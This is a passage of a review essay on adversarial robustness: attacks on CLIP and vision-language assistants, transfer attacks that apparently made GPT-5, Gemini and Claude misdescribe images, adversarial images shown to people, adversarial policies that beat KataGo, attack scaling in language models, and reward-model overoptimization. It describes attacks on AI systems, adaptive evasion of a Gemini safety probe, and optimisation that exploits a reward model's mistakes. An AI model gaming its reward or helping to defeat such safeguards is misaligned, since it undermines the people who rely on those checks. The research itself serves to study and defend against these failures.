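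The attacks used in this training were mild. According to *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, they took two steps and moved each value by at most 1/255, a quarter of the usual ImageNet budget. *Robust CLIP* (2024) tested budgets of 2/255 and 4/255 with two of AutoAttack's four attacks, running each for 100 steps, and reported that undefended CLIP "breaks completely" at both budgets.

One result in *Foundation Model-oriented Robustness* (2023) seemed to show the opposite. Undefended CLIP did better under attack than XCiT-L12, an adversarially trained transformer from RobustBench. But the attack was the single-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues, which can miss failures that a longer search would find.

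*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) compared CLIP with ordinary ImageNet models on several kinds of change. CLIP had higher effective robustness on natural shifts, but was generally no more robust on the rest of the benchmark. This fits the two-cloud model of Miller and colleagues, in which robustness to natural shifts doesn't predict robustness to attacks. CLIP can learn from web pictures about the shifts that occur on the web, but those pictures don't include attacks optimised against it.

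### Adversarial training on web-scale data

Adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet makes CLIP harder to attack but removes much of its robustness to natural shifts. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) tested two fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's CLIP. The first was made with Mao and colleagues' method, and the second with FARE, the method from *Robust CLIP*, which keeps the features of attacked pictures close to those of the original model. Both did reasonably well on ImageNet, but on unaltered pictures from ImageNet-A the first was about 50 points less accurate than the original CLIP and the second about 45. Both were also about 30 points less accurate on ObjectNet.

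Another approach, which takes more computation, is to include attacks throughout training on the web collection. *Double Visual Defense* trained ΔCLIP this way, and it matched or beat the ordinary CLIP models on unaltered pictures. Under attack, its accuracy at telling car models apart was about 75 points higher than that of the FARE model, or almost seven times as high. Extra images therefore seem to help adversarial training on much larger and more varied collections, as they did on CIFAR-10. ΔCLIP had both more adversarial training and more varied pictures than the fine-tuned models, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

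Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, tested whether this kind of training also protects assistants that answer questions about pictures. They used LLaVA, an open system that passes an image network's output to a language model. With an ordinary CLIP image network, LLaVA's performance fell to near zero under strong attacks. They replaced that network with one trained adversarially on captioned web images, then trained the whole system in the usual way.

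Under attack, this system answered 11.7 per cent more questions correctly than systems that used fine-tuned CLIP networks such as FARE. It also scored 28 points higher on CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches captions written by people. Malik and colleagues also mapped the features of networks that had trained against attacks only on ImageNet onto CLIP's. These networks recognised new categories poorly and were less robust, even at an attack budget of 1/255. They were also smaller, so training data may not explain all of the difference.

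Adversarial training of the whole assistant helped only if its image network was already robust, in which case it added another 4.3 per cent in question answering and 1.9 CIDEr points. With ordinary CLIP as the image network, the same training lowered performance both with and without attacks.

Malik and colleagues also tried a defence that needs no training. They applied strong random transformations to each picture before the model processed it, which raised an undefended assistant's performance under attack from near zero to about the level of the robust ones. But the attacker didn't know about the transformations. One who did could include them in the search, so the defence may be weaker than this result suggests.

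### Attacks on current assistants

Outsiders can't compute gradients through a commercial model, but they can optimise a picture to fool several open models and then give it to the commercial one. This is a transfer attack, and it works when the models share weaknesses.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, used transfer attacks to make assistants describe a scene other than the one in the picture. Against GPT-5, Gemini-3.5-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, they succeeded in up to 97 per cent of cases when they used some of the target's answers to guide the attack, and in up to 93 per cent when they sent the target no queries before the final test. They report that the signal-to-noise ratio of the altered pictures stayed above 30 decibels, which means the root-mean-square change to a pixel value was less than about 8 steps on the 256-level scale.

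*Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026) had much less success. It tried to prevent cheating on exercises by altering their images so that an assistant would give a chosen answer. It tested different settings on five models from the GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 families. With changes of up to 16 steps, the best settings produced the chosen answer in only 8.7 per cent of cases on average. The smallest models were easier to steer than larger ones from the same family.

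These results are hard to compare because the studies used different attacks, models and goals, and because 97 per cent is a best case while 8.7 per cent is an average. The high success rates are more informative than the low ones. They show that a picture optimised against other models can redirect some of the most capable assistants of 2025 and 2026. A low success rate under one attack is weak evidence that a model is robust, because a better attack may exist.

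Open assistants also differ in robustness. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) used gradient attacks on LLaVA-1.5-13B and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision. Llama's accuracy in answering questions about pictures fell less, especially at larger attack budgets, but it was also lower to begin with. The two models differ in design, training scale and training method, so the gap can't be attributed to data.

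### Whether human-like models are harder to attack

If human vision is stable because of how it represents the world, models with more human-like representations might also be harder to attack. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, tested this idea on 118 image models. They measured similarity with Brain-Score, a library of 106 benchmarks in three groups. Neural benchmarks compare a network's internal activity with recordings from the visual cortex of primates. Behavioural ones compare its answers with people's, and engineering ones measure performance on tasks such as recognising distorted pictures.

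Hoak and colleagues then ran AutoAttack on every model with budgets of 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255, between a sixteenth and a quarter of the usual ImageNet budget. They chose small budgets because larger ones would have reduced many models' accuracy to zero, leaving nothing to compare.

Average similarity to biological vision only weakly predicted robust accuracy. A model's average neural score explained at most 13 per cent of the variation in robust accuracy (a correlation of about 0.36). The average behavioural score explained 7.1 per cent at the smallest budget, and the relationship was not statistically significant at the other two. Engineering scores explained the most, up to 27 per cent, but their relationship with robust accuracy was also not significant at the largest budget.

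Individual benchmarks varied much more. Many behavioural benchmarks correlated negatively with robust accuracy at the two larger budgets, so the models whose answers were most like people's tended to be easier to attack. Adversarial training may explain this, because it improves resistance to attacks but made networks worse on ordinary distortions in the 2021 laboratory comparison. CLIP shows the reverse pattern, since Xu and colleagues found that vision-language models like it had the most consistently human-like errors on distorted pictures.

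The strongest positive correlations came from benchmarks related to texture and shape. Hoak and colleagues summarise these benchmarks as measuring a preference for texture over shape, but several of them give higher scores to models that classify images by shape. The result therefore fits the earlier finding that adversarial training increases shape bias. A few adversarially trained networks in the sample could produce the correlation by themselves, so it doesn't show that shape bias protects a model. The 106 benchmarks and three budgets also give 318 correlations, some of which would look strong by chance.

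Hoak and colleagues left out seven networks whose first layer imitates the primary visual cortex, because AutoAttack could not run on them properly. Earlier work had reported that these networks were more robust, but Hoak and colleagues suggest that it may have overestimated their robustness, since a layer that hides or distorts gradients can make an attack fail without making the network stable.

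Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, asked the reverse question, whether robust models classify pictures as people do. They used four ImageNet classifiers that were trained against adversarial changes of up to 4/255 and were still 42 to 62 per cent accurate under AutoAttack. With an image generator, they made 1,008 pictures that two of these classifiers labelled differently, for instance as "lion" and "container ship". Sixty people then chose between the two labels with no time limit.

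People mostly agreed with one another. The majority answer of the other viewers matched an individual's answer 85.0 to 86.8 per cent of the time, compared with 48.6 to 51.3 per cent for the four classifiers. The average across the classifiers had to be about 50 per cent, however closely they resembled people, because the two compared on each picture always disagreed and so exactly one of them matched each person's answer. The experiment does show that none of the four was much closer to people than the others.

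A fairer test used 17 other robust models that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3 per cent of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3 per cent of the time. These models were also trained adversarially and may share weaknesses with the original four, which would lower their scores. Even so, a model can resist small changes quite well and still place the boundaries between categories differently from people.

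### Experiments that fool people

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tried transfer attacks on people. They optimised each picture against ten ImageNet networks at once, which makes it more likely to fool other systems. They also blurred the networks' input the way the eye blurs everything away from the centre of gaze. The changes were up to 32 steps in size, large enough to be visible but too small to change what the picture showed to someone with unlimited time.

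The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a series of masks, and chose between two categories, such as cat and dog. For comparison, they also saw pictures with the same change added upside down. The upside-down change damages a picture about as much but hardly affects networks. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed the data. The attacks raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the upside-down version. The average difference was about two thirds of a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.66).

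Another test made it harder to attribute the errors to poor image quality. Elsayed and colleagues asked people to choose between two labels, such as cat and dog, for pictures that showed neither. One example was an aeroplane altered so that the networks classified it as a dog. People chose the networks' answer significantly more than half the time, so the changes carried some information about the target category for people as well as for machines.

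In their own experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues used changes of 2 to 16 steps and let people look for as long as they liked. People saw two altered versions of the same picture side by side. Both might show an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards a different category, and people were asked which looked more like a cat. Nearly 400 people took part in each of three main experiments. Averaged over all sizes of change, people picked the same version as the networks in roughly 53 to 57 per cent of trials across the experiments.

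With changes of only 2 steps, people followed the networks in 52 per cent of trials, an effect size of about 0.2. The same figure would result if the change decided the answer in 4 per cent of trials and people guessed in the other 96. A separate network that the attackers hadn't optimised against followed the change in 85.3 per cent of trials. By the same calculation, the change would have decided about 71 per cent of its answers. The human effect is reliable but very small. When people had to classify single pictures, they made relatively few errors even at 16 steps, so the effect doesn't mean that they mistook an omelette for a cat.

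In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) found far stronger effects by optimising pictures against adversarially trained networks. They limited the change to a Euclidean length of 30, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. A change of length 30, spread evenly over a picture's 150,528 values, shifts each value by about 20 on the 0-to-255 scale. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, without a mask, and chose one of nine kinds of animal.

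| Experiment | Size of change | Viewing time | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | Up to 32 steps per value | 63–71 ms | 4–9 points more errors than the control |
| Veerabadran and colleagues | Up to 2 steps per value | Unlimited | 52% followed the change (chance 50%) |
| Gaziv and colleagues, any wrong answer | Length 30, about 20 steps per value | 200 ms | About 90% no longer named the original animal |
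| Gaziv and colleagues, chosen answer | Length 30, about 20 steps per value | 200 ms | 60% named the chosen animal (chance 11%) |

Changes made with an ordinary ResNet-50 had almost no effect on people at the same budget, and neither did blending in part of a real photograph of the target animal. The effect therefore depended on how the network had been trained. A network that has learned to ignore tiny changes can apparently be fooled only by changes to features that also matter to people, such as the outline of a beak. The strongest effects came from a network trained against changes of length 3, a tenth of the length Gaziv and colleagues then used on people. Training against smaller changes gave much weaker effects.

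### Fooling people or changing the picture

If nine in ten people now see a frog in a picture of a dog, their answer may not be a mistake. Some attacked CIFAR-10 pictures likewise no longer fitted their original labels. Gaziv and colleagues found that the effect hardly changed between viewing times of 100 and 800 milliseconds, so haste probably doesn't explain it. Their changes to the pictures may be better described as an efficient way to redraw them.

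Elsayed and colleagues avoided this problem by treating the answer of a person with unlimited time as correct. Under that rule, an attack can cause errors only in people with limited time. They recognise that testing people with unlimited time would require another way to establish the correct answer.

They offer two explanations for why people seem to resist the attacks when they can take their time. Feedback connections in the brain may make human vision more stable, in which case adding such connections to networks could help. Or people may be just as easy to fool with unlimited time, but not by pictures optimised against networks that lack feedback. People's resistance may not be complete, however. When Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat-and-dog test online without a time limit, people made errors on 13.5 per cent of attacked pictures and 8.9 per cent of control pictures. The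 researchers point out that changes as large as 32 steps might have hidden useful details.

The answer options people are given can also make them look more like machines than they are. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often predict the labels that networks gave to strange pictures, including some that looked like television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, attributed much of this agreement to educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour. When they controlled the choice of pictures and answer options, agreement fell to near chance. Veerabadran and colleagues guarded against such guessing by asking different questions about the same pair of pictures. People's choices changed with the question, so they weren't just picking the more distorted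 picture.

### Why people have no exact worst-case score

Nobody can compute gradients through a brain. Researchers could estimate one by changing each of a picture's 150,528 values in turn and asking the person again each time. At one answer every two seconds, this would take about three and a half days without a break, and Gaziv and colleagues used between 200 and 2,000 gradient steps per picture. A more efficient search would need fewer answers, but people's answers are inconsistent, and a choice between nine animals gives very little information about the effect of a tiny change.

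Every experiment on people has therefore relied on transfer, which finds only the weaknesses that people share with the networks used. The results give upper bounds on human robust accuracy. For example, at a length of 30 and a viewing time of 200 milliseconds, this accuracy can't be much above 10 per cent if the original label still counts as correct. At smaller budgets, the known attacks barely lower people's accuracy, so the upper bound stays close to normal human accuracy and is almost no help in predicting what a direct search would find.

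Resistance to random changes doesn't fill this gap. Gaziv and colleagues estimate that people's answers are stable under random changes of length up to 30. If people still made mistakes on 1 per cent of pictures with noise of that length, and human vision worked like a linear classifier, the formula of Ford and colleagues would put the nearest mistake at a distance of only 0.18, or about an eighth of a step per value. Human vision is not linear, so this isn't an estimate of human robustness, but it shows that tests with random noise can't rule out mistakes much closer to the original picture.

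Training data also make the comparison uneven. Xu and colleagues point out that people have no finite, controlled training set, so we can't say exactly which pictures are out-of-distribution for them. Veerabadran and colleagues think the richness of natural experience may be one reason people are so much harder to fool, and cite two studies in which larger training sets made networks more resistant to attacks. They also mention that people use vision for many tasks, represent scenes in three dimensions and have feedback connections. The experiments on people don't vary any of these factors, so they can't show which ones matter.

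The best reply to these doubts is that people remain far more stable under changes large enough to fool undefended models. Changes of 1 to 4 steps ruin CLIP's accuracy, but people still classify most pictures correctly after changes of 16 steps. Unequal access doesn't explain all of this difference. Veerabadran and colleagues used a transfer attack on the network as well as on people, and the network followed the change far more often. Gaziv and colleagues made a similar comparison with a second adversarially trained network, and people typically needed a change about twice as large to be affected as much as that network.

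Testing people with attacks built on networks still favours people, because two networks with similar designs and training data probably share more weaknesses than a network and a brain do. The gap could shrink if researchers found better stand-ins for human vision, as it did between 2018 and 2023, when they switched from ordinary networks to adversarially trained ones. But for changes of up to 4/255, no published attack comes close to making people fail as often as undefended models do. A developer could reasonably aim for a model that keeps nearly all of its accuracy at that budget. The best ImageNet classifiers are still far from this, with about 62 per cent accuracy under attack. For changes of length 30, a score near 100 per cent would be the wrong aim, because a model that kept the original label would often disagree with what people see.

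## Beyond images: game players, language models and reward models

The Go program KataGo plays far better than any human, but it still loses to opponents that amateurs can beat. This makes it hard to believe that the image classifiers in earlier sections were weak under attack only because they weren't good enough yet. Few of them were much more accurate than people, so their results alone couldn't rule out that explanation.

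### A superhuman Go program with a blind spot

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by surrounding it. The program KataGo learned by self-play: it played against itself and trained a neural network on those games to choose moves and predict the winner. By April 2026, KataGo's public training run had collected about 4.6 billion rows of training data from more than 92 million games. KataGo also explores possible continuations before each move, and programmers measure this search in visits. At 4,096 visits per move, the 2022 version was already much stronger than the best human players.

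Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. It could query KataGo's network but had no access to its parameters, and it could make only legal moves. It won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. At ten million visits, when a single move can take over an hour on a powerful home computer, it still won 72 per cent of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent as much computation as training KataGo.

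The opponent plays Go poorly but wins because KataGo incorrectly evaluates large groups of its own stones that form a ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the opponent captures the ring.

In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, an article about this research, KataGo's developer blamed the training data. Self-play explores normal positions reasonably well, but it produces rings so rarely that the network doesn't learn to judge them, even in cases that people find simple. If that is right, another million games of the same kind would help very little. People need far less experience, since a short explanation is enough to teach a novice how to defend against the attack.

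### Adding the missing positions

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08 per cent of self-play games from positions where a ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original opponent lost all 50 test games against a KataGo limited to 32 visits. The added positions had fixed a weakness that years of ordinary games had not. But when Wang and colleagues trained their opponent further, it won 47 per cent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

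Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo, for which the share of special games had grown to a few tenths of a per cent. They also tested two defences of their own. The first was nine rounds of adversarial training, alternately training an opponent against KataGo and KataGo against the opponent. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer trained on its own self-play games. The table combines their results with those of Wang and colleagues and a figure from FAR.AI's version of *Beyond the Board*.

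| Program | Visits per move | Win rate of an opponent trained to beat it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, undefended, 2022 | 4,096 | 97 |
| KataGo with ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47 |
| KataGo with ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65 |
| The same | 65,536 | 27 |
| KataGo with ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56 |
| KataGo after nine rounds of adversarial training | 65,536 | 42 |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78 |

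The win rates don't fall steadily as KataGo trains on more ring positions. The extra positions may still have helped, because the opponents had trained for longer too. The amount of computation an attack needs is a better measure. Wang and colleagues found that each point of win rate took more computation against the defended KataGo than against the original. After the nine rounds, a new opponent trained with less than 5 per cent of KataGo's computation won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits, but only 4 per cent at 4,096.

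KataGo's gains from training on the special positions were narrow. During the nine rounds, it quickly learned to win more than 95 per cent of games at 256 visits against its current training opponent, but the next opponent could usually beat it with a slightly different ring. People find these variations much alike and about equally easy to handle. The image networks trained on salt-and-pepper noise similarly failed on uniform noise. Tseng and colleagues also trained an opponent that exploits a mistake unrelated to rings. It won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, so training on every possible ring would still not have been enough to make KataGo robust.

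The network's design could also be a cause, since a convolutional network mostly combines information from neighbouring points and a ring can stretch across the board. The vision transformer's defeat shows that convolution isn't the only cause, but design can still make a large difference when the training data is the same. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained two networks on the same million human games, one purely convolutional and one with transformer layers mixed in. On 24 games from the original attack, the attack's success rate was 70 per cent against the convolutional network and 24 per cent against the mixed one. But nobody trained a new opponent against the mixed network, and KataGo's history suggests that resisting an old attack is easier than resisting a new one.

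Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, but finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, because a program that only plays itself may never explore the positions in which it is weak. Neither idea has been fully tested in Go. The latest KataGo network in the published tests is from May 2024. KataGo was still being trained in September 2026, so the current version may be harder to beat.

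### Language models and natural shifts

Early evidence on natural shifts in text resembles the evidence from photographs. *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared older language classifiers with models such as BERT, which learn from a large, general collection of text before learning a particular task. On seven datasets with realistic shifts, the pretrained models lost much less accuracy. Larger models were not necessarily more robust, but more diverse pretraining text could help.

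Those models are tiny by current standards. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on the internal signals of Google's Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The classifiers needed both varied training data and a better design to perform well on many new kinds of input, but the team's methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted to the classifier.

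### Language models under attack

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) measured the worst-case robustness of models from the Pythia family (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and the newer Qwen2.5 family (0.5 to 14 billion). They fine-tuned each model on 20,000 examples of a task with two possible answers, such as deciding whether an email is spam, and then ran automated attacks on the input text. The attack success rate is the share of examples classified correctly before the attack that the model gets wrong afterward.

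Without adversarial training, larger models were only sometimes more robust. On film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20 per cent of the time against the largest. On spam detection, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On the simple task of comparing word lengths, size made no visible difference.

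All the Pythia models learned from the same text, about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so these comparisons show the effect of model size but not of more text. Qwen2.5 learned from 18 trillion tokens, 60 times as many, and model size mattered less in that family. Howe and colleagues suspect this is partly because of its huge training set, much of it written by larger models, and partly because its models span a narrower range of sizes. Nobody has tested this by changing only the text, and the two families also differ in design and later training. The survey of image models by Zimmerli and colleagues had a similar problem.

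Adversarial training helped much more reliably. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model to produce 200 new examples, added them to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary text. Five rounds, or 1,000 new attacked examples, cut the attacks' success rate on several tasks from above 90 per cent to below 20. More rounds cut it to below 5 per cent for models of every size.

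This seems to take far less data than robustness on CIFAR-10, where half a million extra images raised robust accuracy by only a few points, but the tasks are easier and the models had already learned a great deal from general text. The attack success rates also apply to attacks with limited computation, and they rose smoothly as attackers used more, even against adversarially trained models.

Larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to reach the same robustness, but they needed more computation because each training step used more. They were also more robust to an attack slightly different from the one used in training. No model was reliably robust when the attack differed more, so even the largest depended on training examples that resembled the attack.

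To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues calculated how much computation an attacker needs for a 2 per cent success rate on the spam task. For a model of a given size, it grows roughly as

attack computation ∝ (adversarial training computation)^s,

with s below 1 at every size they tested. If s were 0.5, for instance, a defender who spent four times as much would force the attacker to spend only twice as much. When both sides double their spending, the attacker gains.

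With the same amount of adversarial training, larger models take more computation to attack. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model could eventually take more computation than defending it. They extrapolate from one kind of defence, mostly on classification tasks. Their prediction concerns model size and computation, so it gives no reason to expect the same from more pretraining text.

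### Reward models and the gold scorer

Training a language model against a reward model favours answers that the reward model overrates. Measuring how much this harms the answers would take an enormous number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and used the gold model's score as the true reward.

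One way to optimise is best-of-n, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. Another is reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the distribution of answers moves away from the original one. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gain in true reward R closely followed

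R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and
R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. The α term describes the early gains and the β term the growing damage.

For best-of-n, the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

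Random errors in the proxy can't explain why the true reward falls. Suppose the proxy's score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. Selecting for a high score then raises the true reward by a fixed fraction of the apparent gain,

variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of noise).

If the variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real, but more optimisation never does harm. Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mainly from answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding longer answers well after the extra length has stopped being useful.

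### More preference data

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance at predicting the gold scorer's choices. Beyond that, more comparisons raised the true reward and narrowed the gap between it and the proxy's score.

Gao and colleagues tested whether the proxies just needed longer training. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference to the true reward, while using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. Few results in this field separate the effect of data from that of training time so clearly. Larger proxies also did better with the same amount of data, so more data is not the only way to improve a reward model. A simple formula described the effect of model size but not the effect of data.

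Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supplied a formula for data. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the largest KL divergence allowed, they found that the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

Their explanation treats the rewards of different answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M answers and gives no information about the rest. The best of m such draws is, on average, about σ√(2 log m) above the mean for large m, so the gain grows very slowly even with perfect use of the comparisons. The limit on K comes from a separate argument that covers any way of choosing answers.

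They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold scorer and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, increasing M from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the highest true reward, log M explained 99.0 per cent, and M explained 57.1 per cent. For the two larger proxies, √log M fitted significantly better than log M. The trend also held when random noise changed about a third of the gold scorer's choices.

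Under this formula, the 500-fold increase from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M from 2.53 to 3.55. Raising it by the same amount again would take about 1.2 billion comparisons, some 4,000 times as many. The formula also implies that developers should increase optimisation only in proportion to log M, because optimising further risks exploiting the proxy's mistakes.

The experiment doesn't separate the effect of more comparisons from the effect of more varied ones. Every prompt came with 300 comparisons, so the smallest training set covered two prompts and the largest covered a thousand. Some of the gain probably came from training on more kinds of question, and training on 300,000 comparisons from only two prompts might have produced much worse results. Both studies replace people with a gold scorer, which leaves out any difference between the scorer's choices and what people want.

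Fresh comparisons may be worth more than additional comparisons of the original answers. Developers can optimise for a while, collect judgements of the new answers, retrain the reward model and continue. This resembles adversarial training, since the new examples come from wherever optimisation has taken the model. If k rounds each cover an equal share of the distance d, the formula of Gao and colleagues for reinforcement learning gives a final gain of

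R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

With ten rounds, the true reward would therefore be about 2.3βd higher than with one. Gao and colleagues calculated this but did not test it. They assumed that α and β stay the same in every round, and they expect the calculation to fail when the rounds become very short.
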